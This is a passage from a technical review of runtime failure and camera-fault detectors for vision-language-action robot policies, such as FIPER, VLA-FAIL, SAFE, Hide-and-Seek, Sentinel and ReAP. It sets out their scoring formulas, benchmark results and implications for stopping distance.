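| | Success, no fault | Success, three-frame delay | Success, frozen | "Timely safe failure", frozen |
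|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 alone | 93.0 | 76.2 | 3.05 | 0 |
| Timestamp-only hold | 93.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ActFovea | 93.8 | 86.0 | 0 | 100 |

After ActFovea detected the freeze, the robot carried out 2.0 more actions on average, compared with 259.2 without ActFovea's hold and stop. At LIBERO's usual rate of 20 commands per second, those actions take 0.1 and 13 seconds. Stopping prevented a few successes, since π0 alone completed 61 of its 2,000 frozen episodes. The success rate in episodes without a fault didn't fall, so needless permanent stops must have been rare, although short needless pauses wouldn't affect that rate.

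The count of 2.0 actions starts at detection, so it excludes the time ActFovea took to detect the freeze. That time matters just as much for stopping distance.

Yu and colleagues also define a "timely safe failure" as an unsuccessful episode that reaches the permanent stop within set limits on detection time and number of actions, and whose last movements stay small. They count every other unsuccessful episode as an "unprotected failure", even if the arm stood still for most of it.

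That definition may make the timestamp-only hold look worse than it is. This rule pauses the robot when frames are old or repeated and lets it move again when fresh frames return. It held the robot still for 96.55 percent of queries during the freeze, but all of its episodes count as unprotected because it never stopped the robot permanently. A person beside the arm would be much safer with this rule than with π0 alone, though less safe than with a robot that stays stopped.

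ActFovea's results come from simulation with a single policy. Real cameras add noise and calibration errors, which make the gripper harder to locate. The tests froze both cameras together, so they don't show whether a working camera would mask a freeze in the other. Yu and colleagues also don't guarantee that the robot will avoid collisions. Even during the small backward movement, the arm could hit something that moved behind it after the freeze began.

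### A short delay and a permanent freeze

The timestamp-only rule failed every delayed episode because each image was three frames old, so the rule never let the robot move long enough to finish. A higher age limit might have avoided this, so the result is evidence against the chosen limit more than against using timestamps. ActFovea instead shifted the delayed image toward where the joint readings placed the gripper, then checked the resulting commands before using them. This recovered about 60 percent of the success lost to the delay.

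Policies can also learn to allow for a known delay. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) compared four ways to handle delays of up to 20 control steps. Simulating delays during training was the most robust of the training-based methods and added no computing time when the robot ran. *DelayOPSD* (2026) trains a policy on its own delayed runs, which raised success under a ten-step delay from about 70 to 78.7 percent in simulation, and from 46 to 62 percent on a real robot. In *DEFLECT* (2026), a policy trained for delay reaches for where a cup on a moving conveyor will be, not where the old image shows it.

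How much delay a robot can tolerate depends on the task. In tests with moving objects, *RAVEL* (2026) found that raising the image delay from two to eight control steps cut the success rate from 46.9 to 31.1 percent. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) delayed the scene camera of a real Franka arm by one planning cycle. π0.5 still succeeded in all ten trials of moving a box, but in only two of ten trials of picking up and placing an object.

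If the robot continues, it has to slow down to allow for the delay. In the gripper example, at 0.5 meters per second, a constant extra delay of 100 milliseconds increases the stopping distance from 0.125 to 0.175 meters. With 0.30 meters of clear space, the speed limit falls from 0.91 to 0.75 meters per second.

During a freeze, the image keeps getting older, so no fixed speed limit makes it safe for the robot to keep moving. The monitor should have one age limit at which the robot slows down and a higher one at which it stops. After a stop, a single new frame shouldn't be enough to restart the arm. Otherwise, the arm could start moving again every time a loose camera cable briefly reconnected.

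## Measuring how unfamiliar a scene is to the policy

Each check so far tests for a fault that the designer anticipated. If someone swaps the cup for a glass jug and clears half the table, the images are still sharp, bright and up to date, so every check passes. A more general monitor measures how far each new input is from the inputs the policy normally gets.

Comparing pixels works badly for this, because moving a cup by 2 centimeters changes thousands of them and hardly matters to the policy. Most methods compare embeddings instead:

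1. Run a network on normal data (training demonstrations or successful rollouts) and store the embeddings.
2. While the robot works, compute the embedding of each new input and measure its distance from the stored ones.
3. Raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

Measuring this distance does not require failed runs. However, the distance can also be large in an unfamiliar scene that the policy handles well, so *VLA-Scope* (2026) uses separate models to recognize altered input and to predict failure.

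### Nearest-neighbor and Mahalanobis distance

The simplest score is the distance from the new embedding z to the closest stored embedding zᵢ:

d_NN(z) = minᵢ ‖z − zᵢ‖

Here ‖·‖ is Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. To save memory, a monitor can group the stored embeddings into clusters and keep only the cluster centers. The detector that would have interrupted 76 percent of successful runs in Römer and colleagues' tests works this way. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* describes a version of it with 64 centers.

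Straight-line distance treats every direction alike, although normal embeddings vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

d_M(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

μ is the average of the stored embeddings. Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, x and y. In normal data, both average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and they rise and fall together with a correlation of 0.9. The formula then becomes d_M² = (x² + y² − 1.8xy) / 0.19. Two new embeddings compare as follows:

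| New embedding | Straight-line distance from the average | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.05 |
| (1, −1) | 1.41 | 4.47 |

The point (1, −1) is half as far from the average in a straight line, but more than twice as far in Mahalanobis distance. Neither coordinate is unusual alone, but the combination is unusual because x and y almost always have the same sign when they are that far from zero.

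Real embeddings often have about a thousand numbers, so Σ has about a million entries. With too little data, Σ has no inverse, but adding a small constant to its diagonal fixes this. Using a single μ and Σ also treats all the embeddings as one cloud of points. If the embeddings for reaching and for carrying form two separate clouds, a strange input between them can lie close to the overall average. Nearest-neighbor distance avoids this problem because it compares the input with individual embeddings instead of the average.

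*SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) tested the single-cloud version on π0's internal features. Scoring took 0.32 milliseconds. The score separated failed from successful runs well on the LIBERO-Object tasks (ROC-AUC 0.922 over 600 rollouts) and on a real UR5 arm (0.912 over 240). In a separate simulation with 500 rollouts per task group, it reached 0.97 to 0.98 on LIBERO-Object but only 0.56 to 0.58 on LIBERO-Spatial, barely better than guessing. The LIBERO-Spatial tasks focus on where objects stand, so the network's features may be much the same in failed and successful runs.

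The same monitor did well when the UR5 worked at the edge of its reach. Without the monitor, all 20 trials ended with the arm's own protective stop. With it, only 4 did, because the monitor paused the other 16 first. This shows that a distance score can give useful early warnings, although the problem here was the arm's position, not its cameras.

### Random network distillation and learned density

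Two other methods replace the distance formula with a trained network. Random network distillation (RND) uses two networks:

1. Give a "target" network random weights and never train it. It converts each embedding into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers.
2. Train a "predictor" network to reproduce the target's output on normal data.
3. At run time, give both networks the new embedding and measure how far apart their outputs are.

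The predictor has learned to match the target's output only on familiar input, so it has to extrapolate when the input is unfamiliar. Its predictions are then usually wrong, though the error may not be large.

A learned density model estimates how common each kind of input is in the normal data. The version called logpZO uses the same kind of network that many robot policies use to generate actions:

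1. Pair each normal embedding z with random noise n, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution around zero.
2. Train a network v to predict the step from z to n, given a point on the straight line between them.
3. For a new embedding, take one predicted step, n̂ = z + v(z, 0), and use ‖n̂‖² as the score.

With only one step, a high score is mostly prediction error, much as in RND. The network can't predict which noise an embedding will be paired with, so its best prediction is a step to the center of the noise, at zero. A well-trained network therefore gives normal input a score near zero. The intended explanation is different: normal embeddings land where noise is common, and strange ones land farther out.

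### FAIL-Detect and the raised camera

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* compares RND, logpZO and seven other scores within a framework called FAIL-Detect. To test a camera fault in simulation, the researchers raised the scene camera by 10 centimeters partway through four tasks from the Robomimic benchmark. One policy's success rate fell from 98 to 84 percent at moving a can, from 85 to 63 percent at passing a hammer between two arms, and from 77 to 53 percent at assembling a frame.

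The real robot, a pair of Franka arms, folded a towel or wiped up a spill. The cameras stayed in place in these tests, but a person pulled the towel out of position partway through a run, the run started with a crumpled towel beside an unfamiliar spatula, or a green towel replaced the usual white or gray one.

When the best score for each test was chosen after the results were known, balanced accuracy averaged about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on the real robot. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs with an alarm and the share of successful runs without one.) A designer who has to choose one score beforehand should expect lower accuracy. logpZO was the most consistent score, ranking among the top three in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons.

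The scores were learned from the policy's own training demonstrations, but setting the alarm thresholds took extra successful rollouts. The simulated tests used 747 to 989 of these rollouts per task for one type of policy and about 100 for another, while the real-robot tests used at most 30. In simulation, thresholds set on ordinary runs still worked after the camera moved. On the real robot with changed scenes, they often triggered alarms in most of the successful runs. The researchers note that many of those runs were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable.

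On average, the better scores raised the alarm before a successful run would have ended. That standard is too weak for stopping an arm. The alarm times are also measured from the start of the rollout, so they don't show how long the alarm took after the camera moved. Computing logpZO took 33 to 40 milliseconds per step on a graphics card, which is fast enough to run alongside a policy.

The learned scores sometimes followed the images less than they followed simple information, such as whether the gripper was open. This weakness matters especially for camera monitoring because gripper readings look normal when a camera fails.

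### FIPER and uncertain actions

FIPER, by Römer and colleagues, combines RND with a measure of the uncertainty in the policy's actions. The policy generates many action chunks from the same observation. For each future time step, FIPER sorts the predicted gripper positions into bins and calculates their entropy, using the same formula as for brightness levels. Entropy is fairly low when the positions form two tight groups, as when the robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and high when they are scattered widely. FIPER sums the RND score and the entropy separately over a sliding window of recent policy runs and raises an alarm only if both totals are too high.

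They tested small single-task policies, not VLA policies. In simulation, robots sorted blocks, stacked blocks and pushed a T-shaped object. Real robots folded a rope into a pretzel and pushed a chair to a table. FIPER needed 50 successful rollouts for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. None of the changes they introduced affected the cameras. These are the averages over the five tasks:

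| Score | Balanced accuracy | Detection time, as a share of the longest allowed episode |
|---|---|---|
| RND alone | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| logpZO | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Action entropy alone | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| FIPER (RND and entropy) | 0.78 | 0.30 |

FIPER's accuracy ranged from 0.66 for sorting blocks to 0.96 for pushing the chair. At its best overall setting, it caught 91 percent of failures but raised false alarms in 35 percent of successful runs. A stricter type of threshold cut false alarms to 16 percent, but FIPER then caught only 72 percent of failures and took until 47 percent of the way through the episode to detect them. Results were worse when either score alone could raise the alarm, with false alarms in at least 57 percent of successful runs.

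Requiring both scores to be high makes sense when the robot can cope with many unfamiliar scenes, but it is riskier for a camera fault. In Suh and colleagues' simulated blackouts, policies with proprioception kept moving in nearly the right direction for the first second. If a policy produces the same action chunk each time from a black image, its entropy stays low and FIPER raises no alarm, however unfamiliar the image is.

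### VLA-FAIL's distance score

Seligmann and colleagues built VLA-FAIL for VLA policies. It raises an alarm if either of its two scores does. One score is a Mahalanobis distance on the features just before the policy's last layer, where the policy has one token, a list of 1,024 features, for each command in the chunk. In the real-robot tests, chunks had 20 commands for π0.5 and 30 for X-VLA.

These policies start each chunk from random numbers, so the same image gives different features each time. VLA-FAIL removes this variation by drawing one set of random numbers, keeping it permanently, and using the features from the first correction step. It then calculates:

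s = maxⱼ (zⱼ − μⱼ)ᵀ Σⱼ⁻¹ (zⱼ − μⱼ)

Here zⱼ is the token for the j-th command, and μⱼ and Σⱼ come from the training data for that position alone. Taking the maximum lets one strange token trigger an alarm.

Keeping separate statistics for each position improves detection, probably because commands farther in the future are harder to predict and need different features. With one μ and Σ for all positions, the area under the precision-recall curve for X-VLA on a kitchen task fell from 1.00 to 0.67. This area summarizes precision and recall over all thresholds. It is 1 for a perfect detector and equals the share of runs that fail for one that guesses.

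### Action-chunk consistency

VLA-FAIL's other score compares successive plans. π0.5 predicted 20 commands on most tasks and executed 10, so the 10 unused commands cover the same period as the first 10 of the next chunk. If the policy is sticking to its plan, the two versions should agree. VLA-FAIL measures the disagreement as:

c = average of |a_old − a_new| / v

The average covers every overlapping command and the three directions of movement. The gripper positions in the old and new plans are a_old and a_new, and v is the range of positions that the new plan covers in that direction during the overlap. A 1-centimeter disagreement counts as 0.1 if the gripper moves 10 centimeters, but 0.5 if it moves only 2. A minimum value for v keeps tiny disagreements from producing large values when the robot is almost still.

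A policy can change its plan once for a good reason, so VLA-FAIL smooths the result:

new score = 0.9 × previous score + 0.1 × c

Smoothing makes this score slow to respond. If c jumps to a higher level and stays there, the score takes seven policy runs to rise halfway to its new level. With the half-second chunks in the gripper example, that is 3.5 seconds. A very large disagreement could push the score over the threshold sooner, but a hand covering the lens won't necessarily produce one.

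The two scores catch different failures. The consistency score works best when the robot makes rapid, jerky movements, because each new chunk of actions contradicts the last. The distance score works better when the robot keeps repeating a failed attempt or falls back on a stock movement, because successive chunks can then be fully consistent. Both scores miss a policy that confidently stops or ignores its instruction. Both may also miss a frozen camera at first, because neither the image nor the commands look unusual.

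### VLA-FAIL's results on real and simulated tasks

Seligmann and colleagues tested VLA-FAIL on six real tasks: stacking blocks, putting cubes in a drawer, nesting cups, a long task in a toy kitchen, balancing T-shaped objects, and putting a named cup in a toy mixer. They changed the number, color, type and position of objects, but not the cameras. They also tested on LIBERO-Plus, which does include blur, altered light and moved cameras. These are the areas under the precision-recall curve:

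| Task | X-VLA: distance | X-VLA: consistency | X-VLA: either | π0.5: distance | π0.5: consistency | π0.5: either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Drawer | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Cups | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Kitchen | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| T-shaped objects | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
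| Mixer | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| LIBERO-Plus average | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Combining the scores protects against choosing the wrong one, but the combination can perform worse than a good score used alone. On the kitchen task with π0.5, consistency alone reached 0.99, while the combination reached only 0.74.

On LIBERO-Plus, the combination averaged 0.94 for X-VLA but 0.72 for π0.5. Part of that gap arises because π0.5 failed less often, in about 17 percent of runs compared with about 36 percent for X-VLA, and high precision is harder to reach when failures are rare.

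With thresholds set from 100 successful rollouts, the distance score caught every X-VLA failure in all four LIBERO-Plus task groups, but only 20 to 44 percent of π0.5 failures. Adding a consistency measure raised the share of π0.5 failures caught to between 78 and 94 percent, but about half of the alarms in the weakest group were false.

On the real robot with π0.5, the distance score caught 3 percent of failures on the blocks task and 1 percent on the kitchen task. The score's thresholds came from only 20 successful rollouts, and Seligmann and colleagues explain that one unusual rollout among so few can push a threshold far too high. But the score also did poorly in simulation with 100 rollouts, so the small number of rollouts is probably not the whole explanation.

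VLA-FAIL added 3 milliseconds to X-VLA's 136-millisecond run time and 1 millisecond to π0.5's 77. Preparing the distance score took about an hour, mostly to run the policy over its training data. But the monitor has to wait for the policy to run, so in the gripper example with half-second chunks, an alarm from π0.5's features could come 0.58 seconds after the fault. With another 20 milliseconds for the stop command, a gripper moving at 0.5 meters per second would travel 0.35 meters between the fault and a full stop, compared with 0.125 meters if an image check ran on every frame.

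### Penalized detection time

Seligmann and colleagues count a missed failure as a detection time of 1, the full length of the episode. A detector that catches two failures at 0.2 and 0.4 of the episode and misses a third therefore has an average detection time of 0.53, rather than the 0.3 it would get from the two caught failures alone. The researchers calculate this average at every useful threshold, plot it against precision, and take the area under the curve. A smaller area is better, and the result doesn't depend on one choice of threshold.

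The area covers only precision levels above the share of runs that fail, because a detector that raises an alarm in every run already reaches that precision. The worst possible value therefore equals the policy's success rate, which for X-VLA was 0.21 on the T-shaped objects task and 0.71 on the drawer task. Because these limits differ, VLA-FAIL's scores of 0.08 on the first task and 0.22 on the second are not directly comparable.

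Dividing by the success rate makes the comparison fairer. On LIBERO-Plus, this raises VLA-FAIL's averages from 0.18 to about 0.28 for X-VLA and from 0.47 to about 0.56 for π0.5. In a 15-second episode, 0.28 is about 4 seconds, which is early enough to save an operator from watching an attempt that will fail, but far too late to prevent a collision soon after a fault.

### Choosing the network that supplies the embeddings

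The choice of features can matter more than the choice of distance formula. When Seligmann and colleagues applied RND and logpZO to VLA-FAIL's features, both performed about as well as VLA-FAIL on average (all three scored 0.90 to 0.92 for X-VLA and 0.72 to 0.76 for π0.5). When they stopped fixing the random starting numbers for π0.5, RND's score fell from 0.73 to 0.49.

Römer and colleagues reuse the policy's own image encoder because a change in its embeddings is more likely to affect the robot's actions than a change in the raw image. The embeddings of a separate encoder trained on general photographs may change a lot when there is a new tablecloth, even if the tablecloth doesn't affect the policy's actions. Starting from a trained encoder also lets RND learn from only a few rollouts.

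The policy's features can also barely reflect a fault that will matter later. In Suh and colleagues' tests, π0.5 relied more on the scene camera while carrying an object. If the wrist camera went black then, the last-layer features might change very little, even though the arm could need that camera again to put the object down. The image encoder's output for the wrist camera should show the change more clearly, because the network has not yet combined that output with other information.

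Seligmann and colleagues tested a failure detector that used only proprioception and past actions, not camera images. Over four real tasks, its area under the precision-recall curve averaged 0.85 for X-VLA and 0.71 for π0.5, not far below VLA-FAIL's 0.94 and 0.77. A detector can therefore do well in these tests without being sensitive to a bad image.

A reasonable way to monitor the cameras is to compute a separate distance score for each one from the policy's own image encoder, and to use last-layer features as an additional signal. A single score for all the cameras can hide a fault in one of them.

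### Camera faults in the published tests

A detector that notices changed objects won't necessarily notice a camera fault, or vice versa, and results on one camera fault may not carry over to another. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of the policy OpenVLA. Unlike the methods above, the classifier learned from labeled failures, in runs where a black rectangle covered part of the image.

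In further runs with the same fault, the classifier recognized the steps leading up to a failure with a ROC-AUC of 0.972. On failed runs with a jittering camera image, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.689. Even the 0.972 is probably inflated, because training and testing used the same tasks and starting positions. The classifier also raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per episode when the image was unaltered.

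The detector in *Dreaming the Unseen* (2026) compares the embedding of the real observation with one that a world model predicted. The researchers demonstrated it on objects that had been moved. They also put a hand in front of the camera, but only to show that the policy could carry on, so that test did not measure whether the detector notices a blocked camera.

| Method | Camera faults in the detector's tests | Other changes |
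|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect | Scene camera raised by 10 cm, in simulation | Different towels, an extra object, a person pulling the towel |
| FIPER | None | Object sizes and shapes, layouts, starting positions |
| VLA-FAIL | Blur, fog, altered light and moved cameras in LIBERO-Plus, with no separate result for each | Objects and layouts on a real robot |
| *SentryVLA*'s distance score | None (the lighting and camera-shift trials tested how the robot chose actions) | Arm at the edge of its reach |
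| *Dreaming the Unseen* | None (the covered-camera trial tested the policy) | Moved objects |
| Mahato and Ren's classifier | Black rectangle, jittering image | None with a usable result |

None of these tests shows how well a detector catches a completely black or frozen camera. The designer can easily check the black image without moving the robot, by feeding black frames and recorded joint readings to the policy and seeing whether the score crosses the threshold.

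A frozen image still looks familiar, so the unfamiliarity score can rise only if the features include joint readings and those readings no longer match the image. Timestamps, frame counters and joint-motion checks are still needed to catch frozen images.

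## Predicting failure from recorded robot runs

A policy can often handle an unfamiliar scene. In the tests for *VLA-Scope* (September 2026), the policy OpenVLA attempted simulated tasks 1,400 times with an altered scene, instruction or camera view, and succeeded 751 times. A monitor that stopped the robot on every altered input would have needlessly stopped 54 percent of these runs.

Knowing what has changed helps only a little in predicting whether a run will fail. Runs failed 27.5 percent of the time with a new object layout and 77.5 percent of the time with a moved camera, but some runs succeeded and some failed under every kind of change. A more direct approach is to record many runs, note which ones failed, and train a detector to recognize a failing run while it is under way.

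### The input check and the risk score in VLA-Scope

*VLA-Scope* combines a check for unfamiliar input with a prediction of failure. The researchers used ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks, each with 50 ordinary starts and 140 altered ones, and always tested the detector on a task they had left out of its training.

The input check uses the first image and the instruction, before the robot moves. It averages the embeddings of each and passes them to two simple classifiers. One decides whether the input is ordinary or altered, and the other names the kind of change. The check detected 84.6 percent of altered inputs and raised false alarms on 6.2 percent of ordinary ones. Detection varied with the kind of change:

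| Change | Altered inputs detected |
|---|---|
| Moved camera | 100% |
| Robot's starting position | 93.5% |
| Background | 91% |
| Image noise | 89% |
| Wording of the instruction | 85% |
| Lighting | 72.5% |
| Object layout | 61% |

These rates may be higher than a working robot would achieve, because the classifiers were trained on the same seven kinds of change used to test them. A nearest-neighbor score that used only ordinary inputs reached a ROC-AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.95 for the trained classifier. A hand over the lens wasn't among the seven changes, so these tests didn't measure its detection rate.

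The input check runs only once, which is a bigger problem for a camera monitor. If a hand covers the lens one second into an ordinary run, the check has already classified the input as ordinary, and the risk score never starts. The check also missed 216 of the 1,400 inputs that were altered from the beginning, and 45 of those 216 runs failed.

When the check does find a change, the detector calculates the risk of failure after each command, starting with the tenth:

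p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w · x)))

Here p is the risk, between 0 and 1, and b and w are weights learned from recorded runs. The list x has 53 numbers. Seven mark the kind of change. Another 14 summarize the commands so far, including how large the movements are, how much they change from one command to the next, and how often the gripper switches between opening and closing. The other 32 are a compressed running average of the policy's internal activations.

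The researchers evaluated this score on all 1,400 altered runs, including those the input check had missed. With an alarm at a risk of 0.5, and with times based on LIBERO's usual 20 commands per second, the results were:

| Commands so far | Time | ROC-AUC | Failed runs above 0.5 | Successful runs above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 s | 0.69 | 59.9% | 36.1% |
| 30 | 1.5 s | 0.77 | 58.1% | 13.9% |
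| 60 | 3 s | 0.85 | 70.7% | 12.5% |

The policy's internal activations contribute much of this. With only the kind of change and the commands, the ROC-AUC after 60 commands was 0.79.

Each row gives the risk at a single moment, but a robot that stops at the first alarm also stops for brief peaks in risk. By the 60th command, the risk had reached 0.5 at least once in 83.5 percent of failed runs and 50.7 percent of successful ones. About 59 percent of those alarms occurred in runs that failed, which is not much better than the 46 percent if the robot stopped on every altered input.

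Checking the risk only once, after 60 commands, raises the justified share to 83 percent. By then, a gripper moving at 0.5 meters per second has traveled 1.5 meters.

### How SAFE learns from successes and failures

The detector in *SAFE* leaves out the input check and learns from the policy's hidden states, which are the activations in its last layer just before they become commands. It works as follows:

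1. Run the policy on several tasks and record its hidden states each time it computes new commands.
2. Label each whole rollout as a success or a failure. Nobody has to mark when the failure began.
3. Combine the hidden states from each computation into one list of numbers, for example by averaging them.
4. Train a small network, with one or two layers, to turn this list into a risk score.
5. While the robot works, raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold that varies over the run.

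The simpler of its two versions, SAFE-MLP, gives each computation a risk between 0 and 1 and adds up the results:

s_t = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_t

Training pushes this total toward t in failed runs and toward 0 in successful ones. SAFE-LSTM, the version with a memory, outputs a single risk between 0 and 1, with a training target of 1 at every moment of a failed run.

A detector trained on recorded runs can work on new tasks if failures have something in common. In a plot of the hidden states of π0-FAST, a variant of π0, failing runs from different LIBERO tasks ended up in the same region. The policy failed mainly by producing unstable commands that moved the arm into odd positions and out of the camera's view. OpenVLA's failures formed many small clusters instead, but the detector could still learn to recognize them.

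On simulated tasks that were not in the training data, SAFE-MLP averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.78 and SAFE-LSTM 0.77. The best alternative, which measured whether the hidden states were closer to those of failed or successful runs, averaged 0.74. On familiar tasks, this distance score reached 0.81 and the trained networks 0.81 and 0.82, so training a network helped mainly on new tasks.

Results on a real Franka arm were weaker. The researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, 780 rollouts in all, and no detector exceeded a ROC-AUC of 0.64 on tasks left out of training. They suspect that failures at tasks as different as closing a door and unfolding a cloth have little in common. A later extension, SAFECAST, adds altered images and instructions to the training.

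The length of recorded runs can also mislead a detector. LIBERO ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds but lets a failing run continue to the time limit, so a detector that only counted time would separate successes from failures perfectly. To prevent this, *SAFE* compares all LIBERO runs of a task at the length of the shortest one.

### When one label covers the whole run

If a robot grasps a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, a failure label for the whole run also marks the good grasp as a failure. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of a failed run is mislabeled this way. They had GPT-5.2, a general-purpose AI model, find the start of each failure in recorded videos. In LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tasks, failures began on average 40 percent of the way through OpenVLA's failed runs and 48 percent of the way through π0's.

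Adding up the risk, as SAFE-MLP does, can also delay the alarm. Suppose each computation normally adds 0.1 to the total but adds 0.9 once the robot is in trouble, and the threshold is always 3 above the normal total. The total then rises a further 0.8 above normal with each computation, so it takes four computations to reach the threshold. With half-second chunks, that takes up to 2 seconds. In three of four simulated tests, SAFE-MLP's alarms came, on average, after the failure had begun. In one of those tests, the average delay was 27 percent of the run's length.

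Park and colleagues still use one label per run, but they don't apply it to every moment. Their detector, Hide-and-Seek, trains a network with a memory on pairs of failed and successful runs. It calculates a penalty from the highest risk in each:

penalty = max(0, m − highest risk in the failed run + highest risk in the successful run)

The margin m was 1. If the failed run peaks at 0.7 and the successful one at 0.4, the penalty is 1 − 0.7 + 0.4, or 0.7. Training reduces the penalty by raising the failed run's peak and lowering the successful run's, without requiring either peak to occur at a particular time.

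To sharpen the timing, the software also finds the largest jump in risk during a failed run and applies a penalty that pushes the average risk after the jump above the average before it. For OpenVLA, the jump came on average 42 percent of the way through the run, close to GPT-5.2's 40 percent. When the researchers gave the same network one label for every moment instead, balanced accuracy fell by about 19 percentage points for both OpenVLA and π0.

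The improvement over SAFE-MLP was smaller but consistent on new tasks, as these balanced accuracies show:

| Policy and test | SAFE-MLP | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 77.5% | 83.4% |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 80.1% | 89.2% |
| π0.5, VLABench (simulation) | 64.1% | 71.3% |
| π0.5, real arm moving cubes | 79.7% | 91.4% |
| π0.5, real arm with kitchen objects | 87.8% | 97.2% |

On familiar cube tasks, SAFE-MLP was slightly more accurate, at 99.2 percent compared with 96.6. Each real-robot result for new tasks comes from 40 runs per random split, with one task left out at a time. The accuracies are averages over thresholds meant to allow false alarms in 15, 20 or 25 percent of successful runs. Those rates are high for a robot that stops at every alarm.

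In the LIBERO-10 tests, Hide-and-Seek's alarms came before the failure began by an average of 2 to 8 percent of the run's length. In a 15-second run, that is 0.3 to 1.2 seconds. The gripper from the earlier example needs 0.22 seconds after an alarm to receive the stop command and brake from 0.5 meters per second, so the average lead is long enough. But the average covers only the failures that the detector caught, and some individual alarms may have come too late.

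### Monitoring plans and progress with Sentinel

Sentinel, a monitor that Agia describes in his dissertation, avoids the labeling problem because it needs only successful runs. It combines a check for erratic movement with a slower check for lack of progress.

The check for erratic movement, called STAC, compares successive plans, as VLA-FAIL's consistency score does. But STAC draws many versions of the next action chunk each time the policy runs. It measures how far apart the old and new sets of plans are where they overlap, and adds up these differences:

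η = D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + …

D₁ is the difference between the first and second sets of plans, D₂ between the second and third, and so on. STAC raises an alarm if their total exceeds a limit that 95 percent of successful calibration rollouts stay below.

Two single plans may pass an obstacle on different sides by chance, which would raise VLA-FAIL's score. When two sets of many sampled plans are compared, both contain left and right plans in similar proportions, so the difference stays small.

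For the progress check, Sentinel sends a video of the run so far to a vision-language model. The prompt describes the task and gives the elapsed time and the time limit. The model has to reason about the robot's progress and then answer "ok" or "failure".

Agia tested both checks on two simulated mobile robots closing a box. When the box had an unfamiliar size or shape, the policy still succeeded in 41 percent of runs. Three embedding-distance detectors raised false alarms in all of those successful runs. The best version of STAC did so in only 7 percent of them and caught 99 percent of the failures. But its average detection time for those failures was 14.7 seconds, so erratic behavior did not always trigger a quick alarm.

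STAC misses failures in which the robot stalls or confidently does the wrong thing, because the robot's plans stay consistent. In tests with mostly this kind of failure, STAC alone caught 44 percent of failures. Adding the vision-language model raised that to 93 percent, but also raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. The model needed video to be useful. Given only single images of the box task, GPT-4o classified every successful run as a failure.

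On a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. With only ten failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as about 72 percent.

Both checks take a lot of computation. In tests for *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026), drawing 32 samples for STAC took 224 milliseconds on π0.5, compared with 67 for running the policy normally. STAC also doesn't work with standard OpenVLA, which plans only one command at a time, so successive plans never overlap. In the tests for *SAFE*, STAC with just ten samples had a ROC-AUC on new LIBERO tasks of 0.85 for π0-FAST but 0.48 for π0, which is no better than guessing.

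GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to respond. Park and colleagues later tested a vision-language model with eight billion parameters that took 2.3 seconds, but its balanced accuracy was 71 percent, compared with 84 percent for Hide-and-Seek. Both models are fast enough only for problems that develop slowly, such as a stalled task.

### Scoring an action chunk before the robot moves

Agia notes that Sentinel detects failures as they occur instead of predicting them. ReAP, the monitor from Liu and colleagues, is designed to predict what a proposed action chunk will do before the robot carries it out.

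ReAP begins with a detector that scores current camera images. A general-purpose vision network turns each set of images into features, and a smaller trained network compresses them into a short list of numbers and a risk. The training label is 0 throughout a successful run. In a failed run of T images, numbered from 0, the label for image t is:

y_t = t / (T − 1)

In a failed run of 101 images, the first has a label of 0, the middle 0.5 and the last 1. Raising the label gradually avoids treating a normal-looking start as a complete failure, and in the researchers' tests it worked better than a constant failure label for both ReAP and SAFE. The timing is still a guess, so if the arm hits something a fifth of the way through, the label at that moment is only 0.2.

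A second network, the predictor, takes the compressed list and the proposed commands and predicts what the list will be after the robot carries them out. The detector's final layer then scores this prediction the same way as a real image. For most policies, the predictor covers ten commands, or half a second on a robot that runs at 20 commands per second. ReAP raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk passes its threshold.

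To check that the predictor was using the commands, the researchers replaced them with commands from another run of the same task. The predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 76 to 67 percent.

Liu and colleagues mainly report a score that combines accuracy and speed. It averages two figures: the share of successful runs without an alarm, and the average share of a failed run still remaining when the alarm comes, counting a missed failure as zero. A detector that never raises an alarm gets 0.5, and so does one that always raises an alarm immediately. ReAP compares with the better available version of SAFE as follows:

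| Policy and test | SAFE | ReAP |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.622 | 0.701 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.758 | 0.780 |
| π0.5, two-arm tasks in simulation | 0.589 | 0.701 |
| Fast-WAM, two-arm tasks in simulation | 0.578 | 0.651 |
| π0.5, real robot folding cloth | 0.624 | 0.603 |
| π0.5, real robot stacking plates | 0.801 | 0.818 |
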